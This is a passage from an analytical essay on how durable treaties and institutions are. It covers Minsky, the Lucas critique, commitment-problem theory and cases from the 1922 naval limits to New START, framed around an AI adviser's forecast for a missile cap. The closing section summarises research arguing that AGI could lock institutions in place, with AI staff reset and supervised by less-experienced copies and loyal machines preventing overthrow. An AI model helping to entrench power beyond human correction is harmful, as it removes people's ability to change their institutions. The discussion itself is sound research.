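A long quiet period can make precautions look wasteful. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, applied a version of this idea to debt, sorting borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe. "Hedge" borrowers can pay interest and principal from income. "Speculative" borrowers can pay the interest but need new loans to repay the old ones when they fall due. "Ponzi" borrowers cannot cover even the interest, so they borrow more or sell assets to pay it, which reduces their lenders' margin of safety.

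Minsky argues that an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to return to balance after a disturbance, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers magnifies it. Over a long period of prosperity, he claims, economies drift from the stable mix to the unstable one as profit-seeking lenders invent new kinds of debt. If the authorities then raise interest rates to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers. Those who run short of cash have to sell assets, and prices may collapse. In his theory, this cycle can occur without an outside shock.

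He calls the central claims theorems, though this short paper gives neither a proof nor data for them. It also concerns firms and banks, so it applies to treaties only by analogy. Still, the analogy suggests that the ministers could measure the cap's margin of safety. If building a hundred extra missiles takes 18 months and inspectors would notice within six, the other state has a year to respond. After 15 quiet years, a finance ministry might have cut so many inspectors that noticing takes 20 months, which would eliminate that margin even if no one had broken a rule.

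People also change their behaviour when a rule changes, so a forecast based on how they behaved under the old rule can go wrong. Lucas (1976) made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, about the statistical models governments used to compare economic policies. The models contained numbers estimated from past data, such as how much people spend out of an extra pound of income. Economists changed the policy in the model but kept those numbers the same. But the numbers describe decisions people made while expecting the old policy, and people who expect a new policy may decide differently.

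His example of inflation can be reduced to one line:

output = normal output + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so people expect 2 percent. In years when it happens to reach 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal. A model fitted to these years will forecast well and seem to show that a government can raise output by raising inflation. Once the government aims for 4 percent every year and people expect it, the extra output disappears. Such models can also underestimate a policy's effect. Lucas calculated that an investment tax credit might stimulate investment several times more than a respected estimate implied.

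He concluded that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence of whether a model can predict the effects of a new policy. An AI adviser may have an excellent Brier score on questions about the next six months, but nearly all of those questions concern a world whose rules stay the same, and the cap would be a new rule. Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s the critique could explain, but that dispute is about the size of the effect in one decade and doesn't undermine the logic of the argument.

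The sign of this problem is a model that needs constant repair. Lucas noted that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, adjusted them after a run of errors in the same direction, and seldom used data from before 1947. Under the missile cap, the first sign would probably be spending shifting to weapons that the treaty does not count. An adviser that estimated the risk of cheating from years without inspections has learned how states behave without them, which may differ from how they behave when inspected.

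Lucas thought some such forecasts could still work. He argued that people respond more predictably when a government announces a rule that they understand and expect to last, because the forecaster and the public then expect the same thing. By that argument, compliance with a treaty should be easier to forecast when its terms are public and fixed than when the parties keep reinterpreting them in private.

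### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

Some agreements fail because one side expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon traced preventive war, in which a state attacks now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, to a problem of commitment, because the rising state cannot bind itself to be generous once it is strong. In his view, a rival's growing power isn't enough to cause war by itself.

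In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains that a temporarily weak side can avoid a fight only by promising its stronger opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure by force. Once the weak side grows strong, it will want to break that promise. The opponent foresees this and uses force while it is still stronger.

Whether a declining state fights can depend on how quickly power shifts. Suppose a disputed territory yields 10 a year, worth 100 in total to states that value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The declining state could fight now and win 60 percent of the territory, but war would destroy a tenth of the value, leaving it with 54. If it could win only 50 percent next year, the rising state would then have to offer it no more than 45, which is worth 40.5 today. Even if the rising state also gave up all of this year's 10, peace would be worth only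 50.5 to the declining state, so it would fight now. If the share it could win fell only to 58 percent next year, peace with the same concession would be worth about 57, and it would not fight. At two percentage points a year, that share could fall all the way to 50 percent without a war.

The lecture notes *War as a Commitment Problem* (adambrown.info) describe the same contrast in the theory. Fearon had shown that peace is possible when power changes at a constant rate, and Powell showed that it can break down when the change is rapid. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) also found this mechanism within countries, in explanations of revolutions, civil wars and high public debt.

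Critics have asked why states do not bargain over whatever is shifting the balance of power, for example by capping missiles. A cap may slow the shift. But Powell counts bargaining over things that affect future power as a commitment problem too, because a state that gives up weapons now has less to bargain with later.

The ministers may therefore need to watch the state that is falling behind, which could leave the cap while the two sides still look equal. The warning sign is a known date when the balance will shift quickly, such as the year one state's new missile defence is due to start working. A slow decline of the same total size is less dangerous because the gaining side can compensate the other along the way.

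### Moving from one convention to another

Arrangements among many people can also change without any shift in power or incentives, if enough people happen to break the rule at about the same time. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models this with a repeated game in which each person does best by matching what others do. People respond to an incomplete sample of past behaviour and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time in one particular convention over the long run.

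Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, asked which conventions are hardest to dislodge. In one example, couples follow one of three customs: the husband owns all the property, the wife does, or they own it jointly. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other partner, and joint ownership is worth 3 to each. A couple that cannot agree gets nothing.

Where husbands own everything, a woman who insists on joint ownership gains 3 if her partner accepts and loses 1 if he refuses, so insisting is worth it for her once more than a quarter of men would accept. Where joint ownership is the custom, a man who holds out for sole ownership gains 5 if his partner gives in and loses 3 if she does not, so holding out is worth it for him only once more than three-eighths of women would give in. The unequal custom is easier to overturn because some people lose little by challenging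 it.

Such a change takes longer in a larger group. Suppose each man has a 5 percent chance of accepting joint ownership in any year, independently of the others. Among eight men, more than a quarter will accept it in the same year about once every 170 years. Among a hundred, this will practically never happen by chance. Young's results describe the very long run, so a convention that is certain to be replaced eventually may still be in place at the end of a 30-year forecast.

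*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes how social customs often change little for long periods and then shift rapidly, as when foot binding in China almost disappeared within a generation after lasting for centuries. Its models fit large groups of people who cannot influence events individually. Two governments with professional planners are a poor match, so the ministers should give this mechanism little weight when judging the cap itself. The mechanism would matter more if a dozen states observed similar limits out of habit. Signs of trouble would then include more frequent small breaches and a state that gains almost nothing from the limits.

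### Whether decline gives any warning

Holling's lake, described earlier, stayed steady until a small disturbance pushed it into a different state. Marten Scheffer and other ecologists have proposed looking for signs that a system is nearing such a threshold. They expect a system near the threshold to recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect they call *critical slowing down*.

A simple version takes some measured quantity and its distance from the normal level:

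distance next year = a × distance this year + a new random shock.

If *a* is 0.5, half of each disturbance is gone after a year. As a slow variable brings the system closer to the threshold, *a* rises towards 1 and disturbances last longer. Each year resembles the year before more closely, because the correlation between one year and the next equals *a*. The swings also grow, because the variance of the distance is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this variance roughly quadruples.

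The method can miss a coming failure in several ways. A large enough shock can push a system over the threshold even while the system is far from it and recovering quickly. Yearly data are also scarce. Suppose the ministers compare the first 15 years of the cap with the next 15, and *a* has really risen from 0.5 to 0.7. The typical error in estimating that difference is about 0.3, which is larger than the rise. Some arrangements give no signal. In the repeated game above, both states comply fully until the year they stop, so the record of compliance contains no swings to measure.

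False alarms can occur when the outside world becomes more turbulent, because the swings grow even though the system recovers as fast as ever. Even a good signal will often be wrong, because failures are uncommon. At a risk of 2 percent a year, about 10 caps in 100 fail within five years. Suppose a signal appears before 80 percent of failures and also in 10 percent of the caps that survive. It will then appear for 8 caps that fail and 9 that survive, so most alarms will be false. The signal is still useful, because its appearance raises the estimated chance of failure within five years from 10 percent to 47 percent.

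The ministers could also measure the incentives directly. In *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler say that people rarely anticipate sudden social change and usually understand it only afterwards, but in a large laboratory experiment they identified a model that accurately predicted when groups would abandon a norm. The experimenters set the payoffs themselves, whereas the ministers would have to estimate what each government stands to gain. Even so, the ministers would probably learn more about the cap from a rough yearly estimate of T than from a statistical analysis of its inspection reports.

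### Arrangements that grow stronger

All these mechanisms weaken an arrangement over time, but time can also strengthen one. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics often shows increasing returns, meaning that switching to an alternative gets harder the longer people follow the present course. His explanation, as Greif and Laitin report it, is that political results are hard to observe, change requires many people to act together, institutions depend on one another, and those in power can use it to gain more. Pierson had earlier found that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher struggled to cut welfare programmes because the programmes had created large groups of people who relied on them.

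A missile cap could gain supporters in the same way. It would employ inspectors, and the armed forces would plan around it and spend the savings on other things. In the repeated game, this would raise R, the yearly reward for complying. If R grows by just 1 percent a year while T grows by 3 percent, cheating does not become the better choice until about year 47, compared with year 27 when R stays fixed. Modest reinforcement would therefore be enough for this cap to last past its 30-year date.

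Greif and Laitin accept that reinforcement happens but find Pierson's account too vague about what is changing. People who benefit from a programme may not have the power to defend it, so an adviser needs to explain why the benefits lead to continued compliance. Support can also grow while the benefits shrink. In their example, a successful pension system helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children. With fewer workers for each pensioner, the system pays smaller benefits, but pensioners become a larger share of voters and defend it more strongly.

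An arrangement can therefore strengthen and weaken at the same time. The constitutions whose risk fell with age fit Pierson's theory, though the sorting effect described earlier could produce the same pattern. Neither theory predicts in general which process will outweigh the other. An adviser's analysis is incomplete if it mentions only the growing support for the cap or only the growing temptation to cheat.

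### Questions for the adviser

The ministers could put these questions to the adviser before they accept its 70 percent:

1. What would each state gain today by hiding a hundred extra missiles, and how fast is that gain growing? In the model with *d* = 0.8 and a fixed reward for complying, the cap cannot last 30 years if the gain grows by more than about 2.7 percent a year.
2. Which of the conditions that now keep both states in the treaty will the treaty itself change? Missile defences and idle factories are obvious places to begin.
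3. How long would inspectors take to notice a hundred extra missiles, and how long would a state take to build them? Who can cut the inspectors' budget?
4. Is there a year in which the balance between the two states will shift sharply? What could the gaining side offer that year to keep the other in the treaty?
5. Once the limit binds, what will each state's weapons designers work on instead?
6. How much of the evidence behind the forecast comes from periods when states were under inspection?
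7. Which state gains less from the cap, and what would it lose by leaving?
8. Who will depend on the treaty in 15 years' time, and could they stop a government from withdrawing?
9. Which yearly measurements would lower the 70 percent, and how often would they give a false alarm?
10. Does the forecast still hold if both governments read it?

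## Past arrangements that were expected to last

Historians can answer questions like these about an arrangement that has ended because they know what went wrong, but the ministers have to answer them in advance. The histories of five famous failures record what well-informed people said while each arrangement still worked, which gives some idea of how much anyone could have known.

### Naval limits between the wars

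In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship-building race that strained the finances of all three. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold in six years, to almost a third of government spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. That November, at a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that all three stop building immediately and scrap many of the ships they had. The treaty that followed in February 1922 fixed the battle fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited smaller warships.

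Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 percent of American strength, but the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent in exchange for limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. The deal left Japan the dominant naval power in its region.

Many people expected a great deal of the Washington Conference. The Melbourne *Age*'s correspondent wrote that the scheme "marks an epoch in the progress of civilisation towards permanent peace" (reproduced in Papers Past's *Opening of Washington Conference*). Arthur Balfour, who headed the British delegation, called the conference an "absolute unmixed benefit to mankind", as The National Interest records. The novelist H. G. Wells was more careful, writing in *Washington and the Riddle of Peace* that it might prove a turning point or "one of the last failures" to prevent disaster. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge had made a more precise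 forecast, that Britain and Japan would reject the American plan, which proved wrong within three months.

After 1929, the Depression destroyed the prosperity on which the settlement rested, and in 1931 Japan seized Manchuria. Katō had silenced the Japanese naval officers who objected to the ratio, and according to Tadashi Nakatani they did not begin to challenge the treaty until 1930. Japan gave formal notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

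Military and naval officers had criticised the treaties from the beginning, arguing that a country should match its forces to the threats it faces and not to a fixed number, according to the historian Ernest May's foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). That objection applied to any such treaty and gave no reason to expect this one to end in 1936 rather than 1956. The limits looked sound for about eight of their nearly fifteen years. Even when Japan walked out of new talks in January 1936, the *Washington Post* found "no cause for excitement", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, because American and British leaders were confident of winning any naval arms race that followed.

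### The Bretton Woods exchange rates

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods to design a postwar monetary system. Each country would keep its currency within 1 percent of a fixed value, which it could change if its economy was badly out of balance. The United States would exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce whenever a foreign central bank asked. The agreement had no end date, and John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, told the closing session that there was hope for the world if nations could go on cooperating as they had at the conference.

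The Belgian-American economist Robert Triffin described a weakness in the Bretton Woods system in testimony to Congress in 1959 and in his book *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1960). Growing world trade required growing reserves, and miners could not produce gold fast enough, so central banks held more dollars. But the more dollars they held, the less able the United States was to redeem them all for gold, and people would eventually doubt that the gold price would hold. The United States could not avoid this by ending the supply of dollars, because trade would then run short of reserves.

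Suppose American gold is worth 20 and foreign central banks hold dollars worth 10. If their holdings grow by 6 percent a year and the gold stock stays the same, the two are equal after 12 years. Foreign official holdings passed the value of American gold in about 1964, yet the American promise to exchange those dollars for gold lasted another seven years. Like a bank, the United States could keep its promise while owing more than it held, as long as its creditors did not all ask at once. France had been exchanging its dollars, but West Germany's central bank promised in 1967 not to do so.

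Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant disputed Triffin's diagnosis in *The Economist* in 1966, arguing that the United States was acting as the world's banker and that its deficits were no sign of weakness. Others have since blamed the collapse mainly on inflationary American policy in the late 1960s, which Triffin's argument did not require. Triffin was right about where the system would break but less so about how, since he had feared a shortage of money and a slump like that of the 1930s, whereas the 1970s brought inflation.

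President Nixon stopped the sale of gold in August 1971. Four months later, the leading economies agreed on new fixed rates, and he called this "the most significant monetary agreement in the history of the world". By March 1973 the major currencies were floating. The original Bretton Woods arrangement had lasted 27 years. It ran as designed for less than 13 of them, because the main European currencies became freely convertible for trade only at the end of 1958.

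### Lebanon's division of power

In 1943, as Lebanon became independent of France, its leaders agreed in the unwritten National Pact on how the country's religious communities would share power. The president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim, and by a custom that soon followed, the speaker of parliament would be a Shia Muslim. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims and Druze. This ratio was based on the 1932 census, which had found a narrow Christian majority. Lebanon has not held an official census since.

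Fixed seat shares were bound to stop matching a changing population. Suppose Christians were 51 percent of the population in 1932 and the other communities grew one percentage point faster each year. By 1975 Christians would have been about 40 percent of the population, with 55 percent of the seats. These growth rates are only illustrative, and without a census nobody could establish the true figures. An adviser in 1943 could have identified the communities' relative size as the slow variable, but the Lebanese state had chosen not to measure it.

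People disagreed about the pact for as long as it lasted. The journalist Georges Naccache wrote in 1949 that "two negations do not make a nation", meaning that Christians had agreed not to rely on France and Muslims had agreed not to seek union with Syria, but the two had not agreed on what Lebanon was for. In 1958 a short civil conflict brought in American troops. Two political scientists who knew the country's arrangements well judged them differently. Michael Hudson called his 1968 study *The Precarious Republic*, while a year later Arend Lijphart counted Lebanon among the divided countries that had achieved stable democracy by sharing power.

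Civil war began in 1975 and lasted 15 years. Population was only one cause. Palestinian armed groups had moved their main base to Lebanon after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971, and outside states backed rival sides. Someone could have correctly predicted from the census alone that the pact would come under strain, but not the year or the scale of the war. The pact looked sound for 15 years before the 1958 conflict, and to many observers for most of the 17 years after it. The settlement that ended the war gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and kept the division of the three offices.

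### Argentina's one-to-one peso

Argentina adopted its currency board in April 1991, after prices had risen more than twentyfold in each of the previous two years. By law, the central bank had to exchange pesos for dollars one for one and hold reserves against nearly all the money it issued, so it could no longer print money to pay the government's bills. Inflation fell to about 4 percent by 1994. The peg then survived a banking panic in 1995, when Argentine banks lost almost a fifth of their deposits, which impressed many who had doubted it. In October 1998 President Carlos Menem addressed the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund as the leader of a reform success.

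Argentina was already in recession when Brazil, its largest trading partner, let its currency fall in January 1999, which made Argentine goods expensive beside Brazilian ones. The dollar was also rising, and the peso rose with it. Another country might have devalued, but Argentine households, firms and the state had borrowed in dollars because the law made dollars and pesos equal, and a devaluation would have ruined many of them. These debts helped the peg last for a while by making it harder to abandon, but they also meant that its end would do great damage.

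Savers' behaviour gives a dated forecast of the peg's chances. If a peso deposit and a dollar deposit are equally attractive, then

(1 + peso interest rate) × (1 − p × L) = 1 + dollar interest rate,

where *p* is the chance of a devaluation within the year and L is the share of its value that the peso would lose. Suppose L is one half and dollars pay 5 percent. If pesos pay 6 percent, savers are acting as if *p* were about 2 percent. If pesos pay 15 percent, *p* is about 17 percent. The real gap was small for most of the late 1990s and widened sharply during 2001, so the market's warning came with only months to spare. It was also too mild, because savers who chose dollars to be safe lost money when the government converted their deposits into pesos.

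Argentina's peg of the peso to the US dollar looked sound for nearly eight of its eleven years. The government restricted bank withdrawals in December 2001, defaulted on its debts, and ended the peg in January 2002. By the middle of that year, a peso was worth less than 30 American cents.

### Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, resembles the missile cap more closely. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never to build more. They finished destroying them in 1991, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

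Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, explain that American officials had assumed the rivalry with Moscow, and therefore the treaty's purpose, would last. Both sides hoped they had removed the threat from this kind of missile for the foreseeable future. In the late 1980s, only eight states could, without substantial foreign help, build a missile that flew more than 300 kilometres. By 2017, six states, including China and Iran, had missiles in the longer of the two banned ranges, and the treaty bound none of them. The ministers worry about this kind of risk from third states, and in this case it took decades to grow.

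Russian officials said fairly early that they might leave the INF Treaty. In 2005 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised with American officials the idea of both countries withdrawing, though the Americans reportedly did not take it very seriously, according to a Carnegie Endowment article (2015). In 2007 President Putin complained in public that other countries were building the kinds of missiles the treaty banned, and Ivanov predicted that the treaty "will not last forever". That October the two governments invited other states to join, without success. According to Anderson and Nelson, Russia then chose to break the treaty in secret by developing a banned cruise missile. The United States accused it publicly in 2014, and Russia denied the charge. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, according to the Congressional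 Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

New START, the treaty on long-range weapons described earlier, ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, as Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026) explains. The two governments used the whole extension in 2021, so from then on everyone knew when the treaty would have to end.

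The forecasts experts made in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, are a useful test because nobody could yet know the result. In *An Unnoticed Crisis*, Arbatov (2015) warned of "a real prospect" of losing the whole legal system of nuclear limits for the first time in half a century. The causes he named included missile defence, precise non-nuclear weapons and the growing forces of other states, and he thought the decline had probably begun in the late 1990s. A longer paper for the Carnegie Endowment that year added that the existing treaties "may collapse in the near future". *New Cold War conditions imperil global nuclear security* (Johnson's Russia List) reported that more than 40 percent of participants at a March 2015 conference expected Russia or the United States to abandon New START or the INF Treaty within two years.

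Other specialists were calmer. In *Russia, the 2015 NPT RevCon, and the INF Treaty*, Topychkanov (2015) judged that Russia was unlikely to withdraw from the INF Treaty soon because it expected to lose more than it would gain by leaving. In *Fight Over Ukraine Darkens Future of Russia-U.S. Nuclear Arms Control*, Bodner (2015) reported that New START itself was "safe" because both sides were still honouring the inspections.

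Both treaties were still in force two years later, so the 40 percent were wrong on the date. The INF Treaty ended after four years and New START after eleven. Topychkanov was right that Russia would not be the one to withdraw. If the American accusation is true, his reasoning also fits what Russia was doing at the time, since a state that secretly breaks a treaty has no need to leave it. Arbatov's account of the causes has held up well, but his forecast can't be scored because he gave no probability and no deadline more specific than "the near future".

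Later forecasts of New START's end also came too early. As the INF Treaty collapsed, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs called an extension of New START in 2021 unlikely. Ulrich Kühn, of the University of Hamburg, wrote that New START would end too if Donald Trump stayed in office beyond 2020. Trump lost the 2020 election, and his successor extended the treaty within weeks of taking office. It then expired in Trump's second term. Kühn's forecast was never tested because its condition wasn't met, but he was right about how much depended on a single election.

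Little has replaced New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States had not formally replied by the time the treaty expired, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported. In a small sign of movement, China's president, Xi Jinping, did not repeat his country's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts. The association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue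 since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

One proposal is for the United States, Russia and China to promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could easily accept this limit because it is unlikely to reach it. But the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

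### Two arrangements that have lasted

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. The treaty, in force since 1961, bans military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent. It also sets aside seven countries' claims to territory there without requiring them to give up those claims. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has been in force since 1989, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

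An obvious explanation is that these two were easier to keep than the five that failed, because their members had less to gain by cheating, could change the rules more easily and could see what other members were doing. The table compares the arrangements on each point, with the two missile treaties listed separately.

| Arrangement | Gain from cheating or leaving | Changing the terms | Seeing a breach |
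|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | Rose for Japan as it expanded in China | New conferences, where any power could refuse | Easy for battleships |
| Bretton Woods | Rose as dollar claims outgrew gold | Exchange rates adjustable, gold price fixed in practice | Easy |
| National Pact | Rose for communities that outgrew their share | No agreed procedure | Easy |
| Currency board | Rose during the recession | Required a new law | Easy |
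| INF Treaty | Rose as other states built missiles | Both sides had to agree | Harder after inspections ended in 2001 |
| New START | Rose as China's forces grew | Both sides had to agree | Easy until inspections stopped |
| Antarctic Treaty | Low so far | All decision-making members must agree | Any of them may inspect any station |
| Montreal Protocol | Fell as substitutes became cheaper | Two-thirds can tighten existing controls for everyone | Air samples reveal emissions |

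Ease of verification does not distinguish the arrangements that lasted from those that failed. Some of the failed arrangements covered things no government could hide, such as battleships and currency devaluations. Of the arrangements that failed, only the INF Treaty ended after an alleged secret breach. In the other cases, a government left openly, let the agreement expire, or lost control of events. Inspections can deter cheating, but they cannot keep a state in an agreement it wants to leave.

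The Montreal Protocol shows that verification can work when members want to stay in an agreement. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists took further measurements and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Detection took about five years, which was soon enough for the ozone layer but would be far too slow for a missile treaty.

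The ability to amend an arrangement only partly explains why some last. It fits the Montreal Protocol well. Members first planned to halve their use of the main chemicals, soon changed this to a complete phase-out, and in 2016 added a family of gases that warm the climate. But the Antarctic Treaty has lasted although it is very hard to amend. Its members have instead added separate agreements, including a ban on mining signed in 1991. Bretton Woods collapsed even though its rules were more flexible than the Antarctic Treaty's and its members created a new reserve asset in 1969 to meet Triffin's objection.

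The gain from leaving fits all the cases, but it is also the easiest factor to read into them afterwards. Anyone who knows that Japan left will conclude that it had a lot to gain. The comparison is therefore useful only where the gain could have been estimated beforehand. In 1987, the makers of ozone-damaging chemicals could estimate what substitutes would cost, but nobody could estimate how much Russian generals would want medium-range missiles in 2007. Countries have little to gain from cheating in Antarctica, but that could change if mining there became profitable or if radar stations on the ice became important in a war.

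### Why famous failures mislead

Textbooks include these seven arrangements because their failure or success was dramatic, and they seldom mention quieter agreements. The failure rate of five in seven therefore reflects only how people choose examples. The naval limits of the 1930s, for instance, are a poor guide to whether such limits can last. Britain and the United States agreed in 1817 to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, and the agreement is still in force between the United States and Canada.

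Choosing cases by their outcome also distorts the search for causes. A feature of failed arrangements is a useful warning sign only if it is rarer among those that survived. If 80 percent of the failures were hard to amend, but so were 80 percent of the survivors, then being hard to amend is not a warning sign, and someone who studied only the failures couldn't know that.

With only seven cases, a pattern can also appear by chance. If five of the seven share a feature that has no effect on survival, the chance that those five are exactly the five failures is 1 in 21. An analyst who tried ten independent features of this kind would have a 39 percent chance of finding at least one that perfectly separated the failures from the survivors. An AI adviser can try hundreds in a minute, so the ministers should ask how many explanations it considered before settling on one.

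Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more likely in hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with accounts of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who had been told how the war ended judged that ending more likely than readers who had not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know.

May's foreword describes something similar among historians and policymakers. In the 1920s they took the Washington Conference as proof that boldness brings disarmament, and in the 1930s and 1940s as an example of wishful thinking. During the early Cold War, sceptics cited it to show that treaties need strict enforcement. The political scientist Hedley Bull later pointed out that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines. Writing after the Cold War, May stressed how badly the settlement had coped with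 an economic shock. Each generation drew from the same events of 1921 and 1922 the lesson that suited its own worries. An adviser that relies on histories of the conference may repeat whichever lesson was popular when most of them were written.

### Failing and finishing

Some of these arrangements had achieved much of their purpose before they ended. The INF Treaty removed every missile it covered within three years. The currency board stopped inflation that earlier governments had failed to stop. The naval treaties prevented a battleship race for over a decade, although Goldstein and Maurer add that the treaties left Britain and the United States slow to rearm in the 1930s.

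One way to tell whether an arrangement finished its work or failed is to ask whether the parties still needed what it was set up to provide when it ended. The INF Treaty finished destroying the missiles it covered, but it was also meant to keep such missiles from returning, and it failed to do that. Argentina no longer had runaway inflation in 2001, but its citizens had signed mortgages relying on its promise that a peso would always be worth a dollar, and they still needed that promise to be kept.

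New START is harder to classify. Russia's foreign ministry said that the treaty had largely achieved its main aims during most of its life, according to BusinessDay. The American record partly supports this. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 but had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. But Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that "we did lose something" when the treaty ended. Both sides still have the forces that the treaty was supposed to keep predictable.

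Whether a forecast about such cases proves right depends on its wording. An adviser who said in June 1988 that the INF Treaty would be in force in 30 years would have been right, since it lasted about 14 months longer than that, but one who said that both sides would still be obeying it would have been wrong, if the American finding is correct. Under the conditions written earlier for the missile cap, the treaty would have counted as a failure in 2003, after 24 months without an inspection, even though the inspections had ended as planned. Requiring inspections makes sense for a cap, because there are still missiles to count, but not for a ban that has already eliminated them.

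### What a careful adviser could have forecast

An adviser could have known something about each arrangement at the start and more later. The dates in the third column are judgements.

| Arrangement | Knowable at the start | First strong warning | End | Years of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits | Any party could end them after 1936 | Open opposition in Japan's navy, 1930 | 1936 | 6 |
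| Bretton Woods | Gold supply might lag behind trade | Triffin's book, 1960 | 1971 | 11 |
| National Pact | Population would change and shares would not | Civil conflict, 1958 | 1975 | 17 |
| Currency board | The peso would follow the dollar whatever Argentina needed | Brazil's devaluation, 1999 | 2002 | 3 |
| INF Treaty | Other states could build the banned missiles | Russian speeches, 2007 | 2019 | 12 |
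| New START | It would expire by 2026 | Only extension used, 2021 | 2026 | 5 |

The end of New START was the easiest to forecast. Anyone who read the treaty in 2010 could see that it would not last 30 years without a new agreement, and the open question was whether one would follow. The end of Bretton Woods was the next easiest. By 1960 an adviser had good reason to think that the gold price would probably not last another 20 years, but no reason to predict that it would end in 1971 specifically. The end of the currency board was foreseeable from 1999, and from the summer of 2001 any other forecast would have been hard to defend.

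The other three are less clear. An adviser in 1930 should have become less confident in the naval limits, but only Japan's notice in December 1934 made their end nearly certain. From 2014, when the United States made its accusation public, a reasonable adviser might have thought the INF Treaty more likely than not to end. In Lebanon, an adviser could have forecast growing pressure to change the shares of power. That pressure might have ended in several ways, including a 15-year civil war or a negotiated change to equal shares.

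Hindsight also affects these judgements, because the table leaves out earlier alarms that the arrangements survived. The gold price jumped in London in 1960, fighting broke out in Lebanon in 1958, Argentina's banks nearly ran out of cash in 1995, and many experts gave up on New START in 2019. Each time the arrangement recovered and lasted another 6 to 17 years. A prediction of collapse within two years would have been wrong in all four cases, but the recoveries didn't show that the arrangements would last, since all four eventually ended.

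## Whether advanced AI changes how long arrangements last

In the cases counted so far, people made the decisions and did the research that made some arrangements obsolete. The missile cap has to last until 2057, and by then AI systems may do much of the research and decision-making. Some researchers think AI could make arrangements far more durable than any in history. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued for this, but also that AI will pack decades of change into a few years and break many arrangements sooner.

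### Removing the old causes of failure

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years. It defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper first lists reasons why governments have failed to last. Foreign states invade them or set a tempting example. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors want something else. New technology favours people with different values, as farming favoured hierarchies. Soldiers or citizens rebel.

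It is unclear how much each cause mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

To outlast these causes, an institution has to preserve a record of its purpose. A written constitution leaves gaps, and after its drafters die, nobody can ask them about cases they didn't foresee. An AI system that had learned the founders' purpose in detail could answer such questions, and engineers could store copies of it in many places. They could then repair random damage by comparing the copies. If each of three copies independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given point in the record, the chance that at least two are wrong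 there is about 3 in a million.

The institution also needs staff who carry out that purpose. Human officials have their own ambitions, whereas developers could test AI staff in simulated crises and reset them often. But an AI system has to keep learning in order to act well, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system to judge hard cases, and having copies that have seen less of the world supervise those that have seen more.

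Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. With an army of loyal machines, it would no longer depend on human supporters, who can stage a coup or stand aside while others do.

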